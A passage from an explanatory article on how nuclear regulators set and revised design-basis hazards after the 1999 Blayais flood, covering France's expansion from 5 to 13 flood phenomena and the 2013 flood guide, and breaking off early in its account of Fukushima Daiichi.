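# Revising nuclear design-basis hazards after the Blayais flood and Fukushima

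## What a design basis is and what lies beyond it

A nuclear power plant has to be prepared for very rare events, such as an extreme flood, a large earthquake or the sudden loss of the electricity grid. No plant can withstand everything, so regulators and engineers choose a set of hazards and accidents, give each a severity, and require the plant to withstand all of them. That set is the plant's design basis. For example, a plant beside a river may have to stay dry up to a stated water level, and engineers choose the height of its ground platform and dykes to match.

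Two natural events showed that plants' design bases were incomplete. In December 1999 a storm drove water over the dykes of the Blayais plant in south-western France, and in March 2011 a tsunami much higher than the designers had assumed led to core damage in three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan. Regulators in France, the European Union, the United States and Japan then revised their rules. It is less clear how far those revisions prepare plants for unforeseen events in general and how far they guard only against a repeat of the last one. The question also matters for artificial intelligence, where safeguards also rest on a chosen list of threats.

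### Why a reactor needs cooling after it shuts down

A power reactor splits uranium atoms in a chain reaction and uses the heat to make steam, which drives a turbine. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) writes safety standards that many countries adopt into their own rules. Its 2016 design standard, *SSR-2/1 (Rev. 1) Safety of Nuclear Power Plants*, requires every plant to keep three functions working at all times: controlling the chain reaction, removing heat from the reactor and from stored used fuel, and confining radioactive material.

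Control rods stop the chain reaction within seconds by absorbing the neutrons that sustain it. The fuel stays hot, though, because the fragments of the split atoms are radioactive and release heat as they decay, which operators cannot switch off. Engineering Library's *Decay Heat* puts this heat at roughly 7% of the reactor's earlier power just after shutdown, 2% within an hour and 1% within a day, with a much slower decline after that. A large power reactor produces around 3,000 megawatts of heat in normal running, so a day after shutdown it would still give off about 30 megawatts, enough to boil away something like 1,000 tonnes of water every day.

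If nobody replaces that water, its level falls and exposes the fuel. The metal tubes around the fuel overheat and react with steam, which produces hydrogen, an explosive gas. The fuel then melts. After that, the only remaining barriers to a release of radioactive material are the reactor vessel and the containment (the strong, sealed structure around it). Used fuel in its storage pool goes through the same sequence more slowly, because it gives off less heat and usually sits under a lot of water.

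Cooling therefore needs something to move the water and somewhere for the heat to go. Most of the pumps run on alternating current from the grid. If the grid fails, diesel generators at the plant start up. If those fail too, the plant has lost alternating-current power from both the grid and its own generators, which is called station blackout. Batteries and steam-driven pumps can carry on for some hours. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) treated blackout as a safety issue decades before Fukushima because operating plants had sent in numerous reports of emergency diesels failing to start and run, according to the NRC's *Item A-44*. At Fukushima the tsunami cut the power, and *Calculation of Decay Heat Causing Core Meltdown*, from the Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA), traces the accident to the resulting failure to remove decay heat.

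The ultimate heat sink is the sea, river or air that finally receives a plant's heat. A plant can lose it with every generator still running, for example if debris clogs the water intake or high water floods the pumps that draw from the river. In *Results of the Reassessment of the Protection of French Nuclear Power Plants*, a paper from the French institute that advises the nuclear regulator, Vial and Rebour (2007) count both among the weak points of a flooded site and add that such a loss might affect all the site's reactors together.

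### Inside the design basis and outside it

The IAEA's glossary defines the design basis as the conditions and events that designers explicitly take into account, by established criteria, so that the plant can withstand them without exceeding authorised limits. A plant may well survive an event that nobody analysed, but no one has shown that it will.

The IAEA standard calls for designers to identify "all foreseeable" hazards inside and outside the plant. It also calls for a technical justification if they identify an event that could start an accident but leave it out of the design. This is sensible, but it does not cover events that nobody thought of. The quality of the hazard set, which is the list of hazards and combinations of hazards that a regulator requires plants to analyse, therefore depends on how thorough the search for hazards was.

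A beyond-design-basis event is one that is absent from the design basis or more severe than the design basis assumes. The term causes confusion because regulators do impose some requirements for such events. Plants in the United States, for example, must be able to cope with station blackout, although it has never been on the official list of design-basis events. Miller, Cubbage and colleagues (2011), in *The Near-Term Task Force Review of Insights from the Fukushima Dai-ichi Accident*, a review for the NRC, called the phrase "vague, sometimes misused, and often misunderstood". The IAEA uses the term "design extension conditions" for accidents that are worse than design-basis accidents but that designers of new plants must still consider.

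Defence in depth is mainly what protects a plant in an event beyond its design basis. It consists of successive layers of protection, so that the failure of one does not by itself cause a release. The IAEA counts five layers. Good design and construction prevent faults. Control systems catch the faults that still occur. Safety systems, such as emergency cooling, handle the accidents in the design basis. Further equipment and procedures limit accidents that the safety systems fail to stop, and emergency plans protect people nearby if radioactive material escapes.

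Layers help only to the extent that they fail separately, so the IAEA standard calls for independence between them "as far as is practicable". External hazards make that independence hard to achieve. If one pump wears out, its neighbour keeps running, but water in a basement reaches both pumps, their switchboards and perhaps their backup equipment. It can do the same in the next reactor building. Under the revised standard, designers must therefore allow for hazards that strike several or all units on a site at once.

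How serious it is to exceed the design basis depends on what happens to the plant just above the limit. A cliff-edge effect occurs when a small increase in a hazard causes a large loss of safety. IAEA's *Evaluation of design robustness of nuclear installations against external hazards* (2024) explains that floods are the clearest example, because a plant goes from nearly unaffected to rapidly deteriorating within a narrow band of water level. If water rises from ten centimetres below a door sill to ten centimetres above it, pumps that were dry may end up under water.

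By contrast, the same IAEA publication reviewed strong earthquakes at nuclear plants in Japan and the United States and found no relevant damage from the shaking to structures and equipment important to safety, even where the shaking matched or exceeded the design level. At the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant in 2007, the ground outside the buildings was badly damaged, but the safety equipment of all seven reactors survived. The IAEA warns against relying on this record. Many of the earthquakes were short and close by, a type that does less harm than its peak acceleration suggests, and Japanese designers apply an extra load case that other countries do not use. Still, a plant probably has more unplanned margin against shaking than against water, so a design flood level set slightly too low is more dangerous than a design earthquake set slightly too low.

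The IAEA now requires margins above the design basis and away from cliff edges, but it has not settled how large they should be. It acknowledges in its 2024 publication that its guidance contains very little to help quantify an "adequate margin".

### Postulating an event or estimating its frequency

Regulators have two ways to decide what a plant must survive. In the deterministic approach, they postulate an event and require the designer to show that the plant withstands it. The French flood rule of 1984 treats dams this way. Engineers assume that each large dam upstream of a plant fails in turn, whatever the cause, and add the resulting wave to a river already in flood. They then use the failure that produces the highest water at the plant. The method needs no estimate of how often dams collapse, which is an advantage where no credible estimate exists. It also gives designers a definite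 target that inspectors can check. It does not address how likely the event is, or what would happen if the water were half a metre higher.

A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) lists the events that could start an accident, estimates how often each occurs, and multiplies that frequency by the probability that the equipment needed to stop the accident will fail. Adding the frequencies of all the accident sequences gives the expected frequency of core damage. US authorities commissioned the first PRA of nuclear plants and published it in 1975. Miller and colleagues point out that it considered events only by their frequency and consequences, whether or not the rules classed them as design-basis events. A PRA can therefore show that an accident outside the design basis contributes more risk than those inside it.

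An example with invented numbers shows both the use of the method and its weakness. Suppose a plant loses the grid once in 20 years and has two emergency diesels, each of which fails one time in 20. If the diesels fail independently, the plant suffers a blackout 1/20 × 1/20 × 1/20 times a year, or once in 8,000 years. If a flood also cuts the grid connection and disables both diesels once in 1,000 years, blackouts become nine times as frequent, and the flood causes eight out of nine of them. An analyst who overlooked the flood would have reported one blackout in 8,000 years, and checking the arithmetic would not have revealed the omission.

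In practice the two approaches overlap. The IAEA requires both kinds of assessment for a new design, and a "deterministic" flood level usually implies a frequency, because someone has to decide how severe the postulated flood should be.

### What a 1,000-year flood level means

That frequency is normally expressed as a return period, the inverse of the yearly probability that a given severity is exceeded. In any one year, the water has a 1 in 1,000 chance of rising above the 1,000-year level. The chance that this happens at least once grows over many years and many plants, even though a 1,000-year flood sounds remote compared with the working life of a power plant.

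If the return period is $T$ years, the chance of at least one exceedance in $n$ years is

$$P = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{T}\right)^{n}$$

A design level that looks strict for one plant can still leave a large chance of an exceedance somewhere in a national fleet. A site with a 1,000-year level has a chance of $1 - 0.999^{40}$, or 3.9%, of seeing water above that level in 40 years of operation. France has 19 nuclear sites. If they all used a 1,000-year level and their floods were independent, the chance of at least one exceedance in 40 years (760 site-years) would be $1 - 0.999^{760}$, or about 53%. With a 10,000-year level at every site, it would be about 7%.

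The calculation assumes that each year is independent of the one before and that the yearly probability stays constant. A changing climate or a new dam upstream would change that probability. More importantly, the calculation assumes that the 1,000-year level is correct. Engineers rarely have anything close to 1,000 years of measurements, so they fit a statistical curve to recorded floods and extend it well past the data. If the "1,000-year" level actually has a return period of 300 years, the chance over 40 years rises from 3.9% to 12.5% at one site, and from 53% to 92% across the 19 sites.

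French engineers knew about this difficulty. According to Vial and Rebour, participants in the discussions before the 1984 rule concluded that the data available in France could not support estimates of anything rarer than one in 1,000 per year, so the rule added margins. For rivers, engineers took the upper end of a 70% confidence interval for the 1,000-year flow and raised it by a further 15%, to make exceedance about ten times rarer. On the coast, they added the 1,000-year storm surge to the highest astronomical tide. The rule's drafters therefore intended to protect against floods rarer than the 1,000-year event, and the 53% overstates the risk they were aiming for. But nobody had calculated how much rarer those floods were for combinations such as surge and tide.

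Real sites are also not independent. Plants on one river share its floods, and a single Atlantic storm can reach several coastal plants in a night. This dependence lowers the chance that at least one site is hit. If the 19 sites fell into five groups whose members always flooded together, the 53% would drop to 18%, and if all 19 always flooded together, to 3.9%. The expected number of exceedances is 0.76 in every case, but dependence makes them occur in clusters, which is worse for a country that relies on plants lending each other pumps and crews.

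The formula also cannot express the dependence that comes from all 19 sites using the same rule. If the rule omits something, every site has the same error, however far apart the sites are.

These percentages are not the chance of an accident, because a well-sealed building may keep out water above the design level, or the plant's other layers of protection may hold. But they suggest that a regulator with many plants should expect the design basis to be exceeded at at least one of them, and should care about what happens then.

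### How a hazard set fails, and two kinds of repair

A hazard set can be deficient in three ways, each with its own remedy.

Sometimes a design basis omits a hazard entirely. The French rule of 1984 covered five sources of flooding: river floods, dam failure, tides, storm surges and tsunamis. A review after the Blayais flood expanded the list to 13. The additions included heavy rain falling on the site itself, rising groundwater and the failure of water-holding structures other than dams. Finding these sources required looking for other ways that water reaches a plant, because better statistics on river floods would not have revealed them.

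A design basis may also list each hazard but omit a combination of them. Vial and Rebour report that the designers of Blayais had not considered storm-driven waves arriving on top of high water in the estuary. (Blayais was also partly a case of a missing hazard, since the 1984 rule did not list wind waves.) Combinations are hard to cover because there are so many of them. Thirteen phenomena make 78 pairs and 286 groups of three. Most combinations may seem rare enough to dismiss, but this can be a mistake when the hazards share a cause. If two hazards each have one chance in 100 per year and are independent, both occur in the same year about once in 10,000 years. If one storm causes both, they may coincide nearly once in 100 years, so assuming independence would underestimate their joint frequency by a factor of almost 100.

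The remaining possibility is that the list includes the hazard but understates its severity. Fukushima Daiichi had protection against tsunamis, but the 2011 wave exceeded it by an estimated 8 metres. New data and better models can help directly in such cases, but only if someone reruns the analysis and acts on the result.

A PRA does not escape any of this. It inherits the list, the combinations and the severities that its authors put in.

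Regulators who discover a deficiency can make an event-specific or a general revision. An event-specific revision protects against the cause or severity seen in one event, as when an operator raises a sea wall after a tsunami. A general revision protects a safety function regardless of what causes its loss, or improves how hazards are found. For example, regulators might require operators to keep the fuel cool after any loss of power, or to search systematically for new hazards every ten years.

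There is a case against general revisions, even though they sound preferable. Miller and colleagues recall that after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the NRC considered several general safety improvements that did not address any weakness the accident had revealed. Some of the measures adopted in that period never went through a structured review, brought no substantial benefit, and were later dropped. The 2011 task force therefore limited itself to subjects connected to Fukushima. The earlier experience is a fair warning about broad measures that nobody has examined properly, but it is weaker evidence against broad measures in general, because the fault Miller and colleagues identify is the missing review.

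The boundary between the two kinds is also less clear than the definitions suggest. A spare generator is general because it is useful in a blackout from any cause. But if the operator stores it in a shed just above the latest estimate of the flood level, it won't help in a larger flood, which is the event most likely to flood the installed generators. A review of every way that water can enter a site is general for floods but doesn't help with earthquakes. A rule about loss of power covers storms, fires and floods, but it may not help a plant whose generators are running and whose cooling intake is blocked.

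A useful test of a revision is how well it would protect a plant in events that have not happened yet, which depends on the details of the equipment as well as the wording of the rule. If a wildfire cut off grid power and closed the access road, and the plant's own diesel generators then failed, a higher sea wall would not help. A portable generator already on site might save the core, but one stored at a regional depot on the far side of the fire might not arrive in time.

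## The 1999 Blayais flood and the French list of flood hazards

France had a national rule on floods at nuclear plants 15 years before water entered the buildings at Blayais. Basic Safety Rule I.2.e, of April 1984, required operators to calculate a design-basis water level for each site, set the platform under the safety-related buildings at least that high, and close any path by which water could reach essential equipment in rooms below the platform. Some older sites stood too low to meet the platform requirement. According to Vial and Rebour, their operators still had to close the water paths and had to propose further measures that gave equal protection.

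### How the 1984 rule set the water level

For a coastal site, the design-basis level was

$$L_{\text{coast}} = T_{\max} + S_{1000}$$

where $T_{\max}$ is the highest astronomical tide and $S_{1000}$ is the 1,000-year storm surge, the height by which wind and low air pressure push the sea above its predicted tide. At French coastal plants the tidal range is 6 to 10 metres and the 1,000-year surge is about 2 metres. For a river site, engineers took the higher of two levels:

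$$L_{\text{river}} = \max\left\{\,h(1.15\,Q_{1000}),\; h(Q_{\text{dam}})\,\right\}$$

Here $h$ converts a river flow into a water level at the site, usually with a numerical model. $Q_{1000}$ is the upper end of the 70% confidence interval for the 1,000-year flow. $Q_{\text{dam}}$ is the flow after the worst dam failure upstream, on a river already carrying its 100-year flood or the largest flood on record, whichever is greater. For estuary sites, which both the sea and the river can flood, the flood level was the highest result from three calculations: the coastal formula, the 1,000-year river flow at the highest tide, and the dam-failure flood at an average tide.

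The rule's formulas had no separate term for tsunamis. Engineers drew their surge statistics from every abnormally high sea level on record, whatever its cause, and the rule's drafters assumed that the 1,000-year surge covered tsunamis. The rule also left out wind waves, so all its formulas give the height of still water. Waves can carry water over a dyke whose top is well above that level.

Blayais has four reactors on marshy ground beside the Gironde estuary, 50 kilometres north-west of Bordeaux. The sea affects water levels there more than the river does, so Électricité de France (EDF), which runs the country's nuclear power plants, used the coastal method. The platform stands 4.5 metres above the French reference sea level. After the 1984 rule took effect, EDF added a dyke around the site, 5.2 metres high along the estuary and 4.75 metres on the other sides. In the late 1990s it recalculated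 the worst case, found the dyke too low, and planned to raise the estuary side to 5.7 metres in 2002.

### The night of 27 December 1999

The storm came from the Atlantic. Air pressure near the plant fell below 985 hectopascals, and the wind reached 180 to 200 kilometres an hour. Units 1, 2 and 4 were at full power. Unit 3 was about to restart after refuelling, and the water in its cooling circuit reached only the middle of the main pipes, which leaves less water to boil away if cooling stops.

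The storm had already raised the water level in the estuary, and the wind drove waves 1.5 to 2 metres high. At about 9.30 p.m. the waves began to wash over the dyke, mostly along its northern part, in front of Units 1 and 2. More water came from the flooded marsh along an access road in the north-west corner. Branches caught in the gates there later showed that the water had been about 30 centimetres deep.

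Thirty centimetres of water did harm because the buildings were not sealed. The water leaked past metal plates and concrete panels into trenches for cables and steam pipes, and then ran into underground galleries. The joints between these galleries and the nuclear buildings were not watertight either. In Unit 1 the rising water burst open a fire door between a gallery and the electrical building. It spread through that building into Unit 2's adjoining electrical building, and through the openings around pipes into the basement of the fuel building. In all, about 100,000 cubic metres of water flooded the area of Units 1 and 2.

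Each unit has four essential service water pumps, which carry heat from safety equipment to the estuary. They are installed in two separate pairs, and any one pump can provide all the flow needed. Unit 1 lost one pair when water covered the motors, but the other pair remained available. In each of Units 1 and 2, the flood also reached the two pumps that inject emergency water into the reactor at low pressure and the two that spray water inside the containment. EDF treated all eight as unavailable. Water in other rooms disabled some electrical switchboards. Units 3 and 4 had a different layout of trenches and took in only a little water, in one gallery.

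Floodwater and fallen trees blocked the roads, so nobody could reach the site until about 2 a.m. The people already there had to manage for several hours without help.

### How near it came to an accident

EPTA's *Monitoring safety and security in nuclear installations*, a summary from a network of European parliamentary technology offices, reports that two of the four units shut down and that the event was rated level 2 on the international scale, which runs to 7. *Renforcement de la protection contre l'inondation du front de Gironde sur le*, a paper by Aelbrecht, Benoit and Allilaire on the strengthened sea wall, states that the flood did not compromise the plant's overall safety. That seems a fair description of the outcome. Unit 1 still had two working service water pumps, and the flooded injection and spray pumps are needed mainly if a pipe breaks in the reactor's cooling circuit, which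 a storm is unlikely to cause.

A reactor has two emergency injection pumps so that one can fail. At Blayais, a single flood disabled both, along with both spray pumps, in two reactors because the pumps stood at the bottom of the same buildings. If the water had also reached the second pair of service water pumps, Unit 1 would have lost its route to the ultimate heat sink during a storm that could also bring down the grid lines. Steam-driven pumps and stored water would then have given operators some hours, but the roads were closed for part of that night. The event was probably several failures short of melting fuel, but the water that caused the first failures could also have caused the next ones.

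The existing rule might have prevented some of this. EDF built the dyke because the calculated water level was too high for the platform, and in that case the 1984 rule required it to close the water paths below. The unsealed galleries suggest that EDF had not fully done so, and adding hazards to the list does not correct that kind of failure.

The list of flood hazards also does not address the delay in raising the dyke. EDF had used its existing methods to find the problem and had scheduled the work, but a wait of a few years can be riskier than it looks. If storms overtop a dyke once in 100 years on average, to take an invented figure, a four-year wait carries a 4% chance of a flood. If ten independent sites each wait that long, the chance that at least one floods is about one in three. It is sensible to protect a site in the meantime with quicker measures, such as sealing the galleries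 or setting up a good flood warning, neither of which Blayais had on the night of the flood.

A 5.7-metre dyke might not have kept the site dry. Waves of 1.5 to 2 metres have crests roughly 0.75 to 1 metre above still water, so an extra half metre would have reduced the overtopping but not necessarily stopped it.

### From 5 phenomena to 13

In March 2000 EDF began to discuss a new approach with the regulator, the Autorité de sûreté nucléaire (ASN), and the regulator's technical adviser, the Institut de radioprotection et de sûreté nucléaire (IRSN). They first listed every phenomenon that could flood a site, regardless of how often it occurs in France. Then they removed phenomena that geography rules out at all 19 French sites, and merged those whose effects another phenomenon already covers, such as ice jams, which they put under river floods. Thirteen phenomena remained, which were the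 five from the 1984 rule and the eight below.

| Added phenomenon | How engineers set its severity |
|---|---|
| Wind waves at sea | 100-year offshore waves, modelled as they travel to the shore over an extreme sea level |
| Wind waves on a river, channel or estuary | Waves that a 100-year wind raises over the available stretch of water |
| Swell from valves or pumps | A sudden stop or closure, postulated and then modelled |
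| Failure of canal banks, ponds or tanks | Collapse or leakage after an earthquake, explosion, aircraft crash or water damage |
| Break in a cooling circuit | About 20 cubic metres a second, until staff isolate the break within 20 minutes |
| Short, intense rain | 100-year rain over minutes or tens of minutes |
| Long, steady rain | Up to 100-year rain, usually over 24 hours, with the drains out of use |
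| Rising groundwater | The level that follows from a river flood, high sea, rain or burst pond |

The order of work probably mattered more than the final number. Engineers who begin with frequency tend to drop hazards that have no data, and may never find out that those hazards could reach the plant. The cooling-circuit break, which has nothing to do with storms, is a good example. Vial and Rebour compare it to an event at the Spanish plant Vandellòs. At the assumed rate, it would release up to 24,000 cubic metres, about a quarter of the volume that flooded Blayais.

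For each phenomenon, engineers also worked out how fast the water rises and how long it stays high, because these determine whether staff can close a door or set up a pump before the water arrives.

### Choosing the combinations

Engineers then had to decide which phenomena could occur together and how severe to assume each would be. They kept the six water-level calculations of the 1984 rule and added eight combinations, three hazards that act alone, and four cases of rising groundwater, for a total of 21 hazards.

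Their main criterion was whether the phenomena depend on each other. On the coast, one storm raises both the sea and the waves, so they added 100-year waves to the full design-basis sea level. They saw no direct link between a river flood and a strong wind at the site, so on rivers they added 100-year waves to the 1,000-year flood without its 15% margin. In a few cases they also used rough ideas of probability. They combined 10-year rain on the site with a design-basis river flood, but not with a dam-failure flood, which they considered rare enough already.

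These choices rest on expert judgement, and nobody attached a probability to any combination. In the coastal case, if surge and wave heights were perfectly correlated, the storm that brings the 1,000-year surge would also bring roughly 1,000-year waves, and the assumed 100-year waves would be too small. But the method also assumes that the surge arrives at the highest possible tide, which few real storms would do. The two errors work in opposite directions, and it is hard to tell which is larger without a joint probability calculation.

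### What changed at the plants

The main physical change was a watertight area at every plant. It encloses the underground parts of the buildings that hold the equipment needed for a safe shutdown and, where the site requires it, the walls above ground up to a set height. EDF had to find every opening, including pipe and cable penetrations, doors and hatches, and plug it with material that had passed a qualification test. It also had to look for ways around the barrier, such as drain lines that could carry water back in. The planners assumed that some water would leak through, so they provided sump pumps and mobile pumps, with emergency power for both.

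They also added warning systems with four phases: stand-by, vigilance, early warning and alert. In the early phases, staff close dyke openings and doors, bring in mobile pumps, and fill the diesel fuel and cooling water tanks. In the alert phase, they bring the reactors to a safe shutdown. EDF set the triggers so that staff can finish all of this before the water threatens the plant.

Accident procedures had generally assumed that only one reactor would be in trouble. EDF adapted them to cover a flood that affects every reactor on the site and cuts the roads, and to cover losing the heat sink and the grid at the same time. It also made extra staffing arrangements for an isolated site and classed all the flood defences as safety-related, so they need maintenance and regular tests.

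The review found weaknesses at many sites besides Blayais. At 10 of the 19 sites, a river flood, dam failure or high sea with waves could put water on the platform of the nuclear buildings. Rain on the site was a problem at 5 sites, burst water-holding structures at 3, and swell from pumps or valves at 1. Nine sites could lose their grid connection and 8 their road access. At 6 sites, water could disable equipment that filters or monitors the cooling water intake. Debris could clog the intakes at every site. Only two coastal sites needed no flood warning system.

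These figures are good evidence that the review was more than a response to one storm. A regulator that only wanted to prevent a repeat of the Blayais flood would have raised the sea dykes. The review covered heavy rain at other sites and the basins of their cooling towers, although nothing at Blayais had pointed to either.

EDF and its regulator, ASN, did not complete the review until 2007, and some of the works were still unfinished when the Fukushima accident happened in 2011. In *Complementary safety assessments French nuclear safety*, written after that accident, ASN judged that the review provided for a high level of protection, and required EDF to finish the works by 2014. Its inspectors had also found that watertight areas were poorly managed at several sites. More seriously, although the list of floods was much better than before Blayais, EDF's analyses showed that at some plants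 a flood slightly larger than the listed ones could still cause a cliff-edge effect, with total loss of electrical power.

### The flood guide of 2013

The 1984 rule stayed in force throughout this period, although the plants now followed a wider method. To replace it, ASN set up a working group in 2005, received a first draft in December 2009, and held a public consultation in 2010 that drew more than 350 proposed changes. ASN approved the final text, Guide No. 13, on 8 January 2013.

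The guide defines 11 "reference flood situations". Five apply to all sites: local rain, a flood on a small river basin, failure of structures or pipes, swell in channels, and rising groundwater. River sites add floods on a large river basin, dam failures and wind waves. Coastal sites add high sea level, waves, and seiches, which are slow oscillations in a harbour or channel. There are 11 situations rather than 21 because each one now includes the combinations. The guide covers all major nuclear installations, including laboratories and fuel factories, while the old rule applied to power reactors. It makes recommendations, so operators may use another method if they explain why.

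The largest conceptual change is a numerical target. IRSN's *Guide pour la protection des installations nucléaires de base contre les inondations* (2012) explains that the drafters aimed for a yearly chance of about 1 in 10,000, including uncertainties, that a flood exceeds any given reference situation. The situations are still deterministic, but experts chose their margins with the target in mind. Bon Pote's *Nuclear Safety and Climate Change (2/2)* notes that the same figure has since become a European reference for all natural hazards.

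The treatment of local rain shows how the drafters dealt with limited data. *Un nouveau guide sur la protection des installations nucléaires contre l'inondation d'origine* (2014), an article from IRSN, reports that local rain needed an original approach to take account of the target. ASN's guide uses the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for 100-year rain. Under the guide, the operator then shows that the plant can cope with an hour of this rain while every drain is blocked. This assumption is meant to cover both real blockages and rain rarer than the 100-year event.

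For the coast, the formula becomes

$$L_{\text{2013}} = T_{\max} + S_{1000}^{\,70\%} + 1\text{ m} + \Delta$$

The surge is now taken as the upper end of its 70% confidence interval, and $\Delta$ is the expected rise in sea level until the next safety review. The extra metre allows for outliers, which are surges at several measuring stations that were far too large to fit the usual statistical curves. Waves are added to the resulting level.

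The table applies the three methods to an imaginary site with an 8-metre tidal range, a 2-metre surge and 2-metre waves. The confidence margin of 0.3 metres and the sea-level rise of 0.05 metres are also assumptions. The crest height is a simple stand-in for the amount of water that waves throw over the defences, which real assessments calculate.

| Metres above mean sea level | 1984 rule | After Blayais | 2013 guide |
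|---|---|---|---|
| Highest tide | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 1,000-year surge | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Confidence margin | none | none | 0.3 |
| Allowance for outliers | none | none | 1.0 |
| Sea-level rise to next review | none | none | 0.05 |
| **Still-water level** | **6.0** | **6.0** | **7.35** |
| Wave crests above still water | none | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| **Level of wave crests** | **6.0** | **7.0** | **8.35** |

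The review after the Blayais flood added waves, which had been left out, but did not change the still-water level. The guide then raised that level by 1.35 metres, including 1 metre to allow for errors in the surge statistics. Climate change adds very little over ten years, but its effect accumulates over the life of a plant.

A metre may seem a lot, but the result is very sensitive to the surge. If $R(s)$ is the yearly frequency of surges above $s$ at high tide, and a share $p_i$ of high tides reach height $T_i$, the sea exceeds a level $z$ with yearly frequency

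$$F(z) = \sum_i p_i\, R(z - T_i)$$

Suppose that 1% of high tides at the imaginary site reach 4.0 metres, 19% reach 3.5 and 80% reach 2.5, and that each extra 0.4 metres makes a surge ten times rarer. The old level of 6.0 metres then has a return period of nearly 50,000 years. But if the true 1,000-year surge is 3 metres instead of 2, the return period falls to about 150 years. The 1984 formula could be very cautious or quite inadequate, depending on the 1,000-year surge, which is extrapolated. Operators may now use a joint calculation of this kind instead of the fixed sum of tide and surge, with a target of 10,000 years, provided their surge statistics handle outliers properly.

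Although the guide came out almost two years after Fukushima, it sets no separate tsunami level for the Atlantic and Channel coasts. ASN argues that no geological structure near these coasts could produce a major tsunami, and that the fifteen or so suspected tsunamis since the eighteenth century did only light damage, less than storms have. The second argument is weak on its own, because even 300 years without a damaging tsunami cannot rule out, at 95% confidence, a yearly chance as high as 1 in 100. The case rests mainly on the geology, which is a reasonable basis, but sea-level measurements cannot confirm it.

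Other parts of the guide would help with errors that nobody has noticed yet. Operators must look for cliff-edge effects above each reference situation. They should prefer defences that need neither people nor power, and defences that are easy to raise later. They must analyse any flood near the site that exceeds 100-year values, and may need to recalculate the hazard before the next review. In *Avis relatif au projet de guide pour la protection des installations nucléaires* (2012), ASN's standing expert groups (GPR-GPU) called the guide's search for phenomena robust for existing French civil sites, but warned that it might not cover the particular features of other sites. The coastal method is also insufficient for the Mediterranean.

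### French flood assessments in 2025 and 2026

ASN and IRSN merged in January 2025 to form ASNR, which still lists the 2013 guide. Operators apply the guide mainly through the safety reviews that each French reactor undergoes every ten years, so a new method reaches the plants slowly. An October 2019 ASN decision on Blayais (ASN, 2019) still cited the 1984 rule.

Blayais is now in its fourth round of these reviews. The outage for Unit 1 began on 31 July 2022, according to EDF's *Rapport comportant les conclusions du réexamen périodique (RCR) du réacteur n°1*. The new flood rules assume a higher water level than EDF had used to size the existing defences, according to its *Demande d'examen au cas par cas préalable à la réalisation éventuelle d'une* (2021). EDF proposed to raise and widen about 2,350 metres of dyke on the marsh side and add a watertight screen to stop water seeping underneath.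 ASN's *Décision no CODEP-BDX-2023-040382* (2023) dealt with extending the project to the estuary side, where EDF wanted to raise the wall that breaks the waves. According to EDF's *Note de présentation*, by the time the public inquiry file for Unit 1 appeared in 2025, EDF had raised the dyke around the site and was still working on about a kilometre of that wall.

EDF has recalculated the flood level at Blayais and found the defences too low at least twice since the 1984 rule, in the late 1990s and again for the current review. This is partly what a ten-yearly review should do, but it also suggests some caution about the present figure.

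The methods are still changing. For the current review, EDF has added probabilistic risk assessments for river floods and high sea levels, and it now studies how the plant behaves in climatic events rarer than 1 in 10,000 per year. EDF (2023) presented a method that estimates the 1,000-year surge by pooling surge records from a whole region, which helps with outliers that a single station's record misses. Robert (2022) reports in *Better estimating the risk of coastal flooding for nuclear power plants* that a French and Canadian team, including IRSN researchers, found biases in current estimates of coastal flood risk and proposed a better use of historical records. On climate, IRSN (2024) argued that operators can and must quantify changes in sea level in the safety case.

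Deadlines for safety improvements remain long. Under the schedule described in ASNR (2026) for the 900-megawatt reactors, which include those at Blayais, some modifications must be ready when a reactor restarts after its ten-yearly outage, others up to four years later, and the rest up to six years later. The schedule covers safety improvements of every kind, and the last of them at Blayais Unit 1 could be due about thirty years after the flood.

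### Which changes reached beyond floods

The 13 phenomena, the 21 hazards, the watertight areas and the warning systems all concern water. They cover a broad range of floods, including kinds that had not happened at a French plant.

The procedures for an isolated site, for several reactors in trouble at once, and for the simultaneous loss of the grid and the heat sink could help in many other events. But most of the preparation starts with a flood warning. Staff fill the tanks, call in colleagues and shut the reactors down in the hours before the water arrives. An earthquake comes without such warning, so the plant would have to manage with whatever was already in the tanks.

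Later work closed part of this gap. ASN's *Rapport d'instruction* on Blayais Units 2 to 4 describes studies for the previous ten-yearly review, in which EDF had to show that its plants hold enough water, fuel and oil to survive a total loss of the heat sink or the grid after any external hazard. ASN took its position on the generic part of that review after an expert meeting in November 2008, more than two years before Fukushima, and was satisfied with the reserves at all the 900-megawatt reactors. This was a fully general revision, but after Fukushima ASN still concluded that plants needed more protection against very long losses of power or cooling across a whole site, and it ordered the hardened core.

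The engineers who listed every route by which water could enter a plant did not search as broadly for hazards from heat, wind or ice. EDF's programme for extreme heat followed the heatwaves of 2003 and 2006. It set new temperature limits, including an exceptional air temperature of 43.6°C at Blayais. EDF made most of the resulting changes between 2013 and 2017.

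## The tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi and Japan's new rules

When the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) designed Fukushima Daiichi in the 1960s, it based the design tsunami on a single event, the 1960 Chilean tsunami, which had reached 3.1 metres at the nearby port of Onahama. TEPCO put the seawater pumps 4 metres above sea level, the main buildings of Units 1 to 4 at 10 metres, and those of Units 5 and 6 at 13 metres.

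The company revised the figure several times. The US National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident for Improving Safety* (2014) lists the estimates. They are easy to misread because a tsunami reaches a greater height when it runs up a slope than it does at the shore.

| Year | Basis of the estimate | Height at the shore (m) | Height reached on land (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
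| 1966 | 1960 tsunami from Chile | 3.1 | – |
| 2002 | New method from Japan's civil engineers | 5.7 | below 10 |
| 2008 | Trial: magnitude 8.2 earthquake off Fukushima | 8.4–10.2 | 13.7–15.7 |
| 2008 | Trial: repeat of a tsunami in the year 869 | 8.7–9.2 | – |
| 2009 | 2002 method with new seabed and tide data | 6.1 | – |
| 2011 | The actual tsunami | about 13 | 14–15 |

TEPCO acted on the 2002 and 2009 tsunami estimates, mainly by raising the seawater pump motors, but not on the two trial calculations from 2008.

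### How three reactors melted

The earthquake struck at 2.46 p.m. on 11 March 2011. Units 1, 2 and 3 were running and shut down automatically, and the other three were already out of service. The shaking cut every connection to the grid, but the emergency diesel generators started. The IAEA Director General's report, *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015), found no sign that the earthquake had damaged the main safety features.

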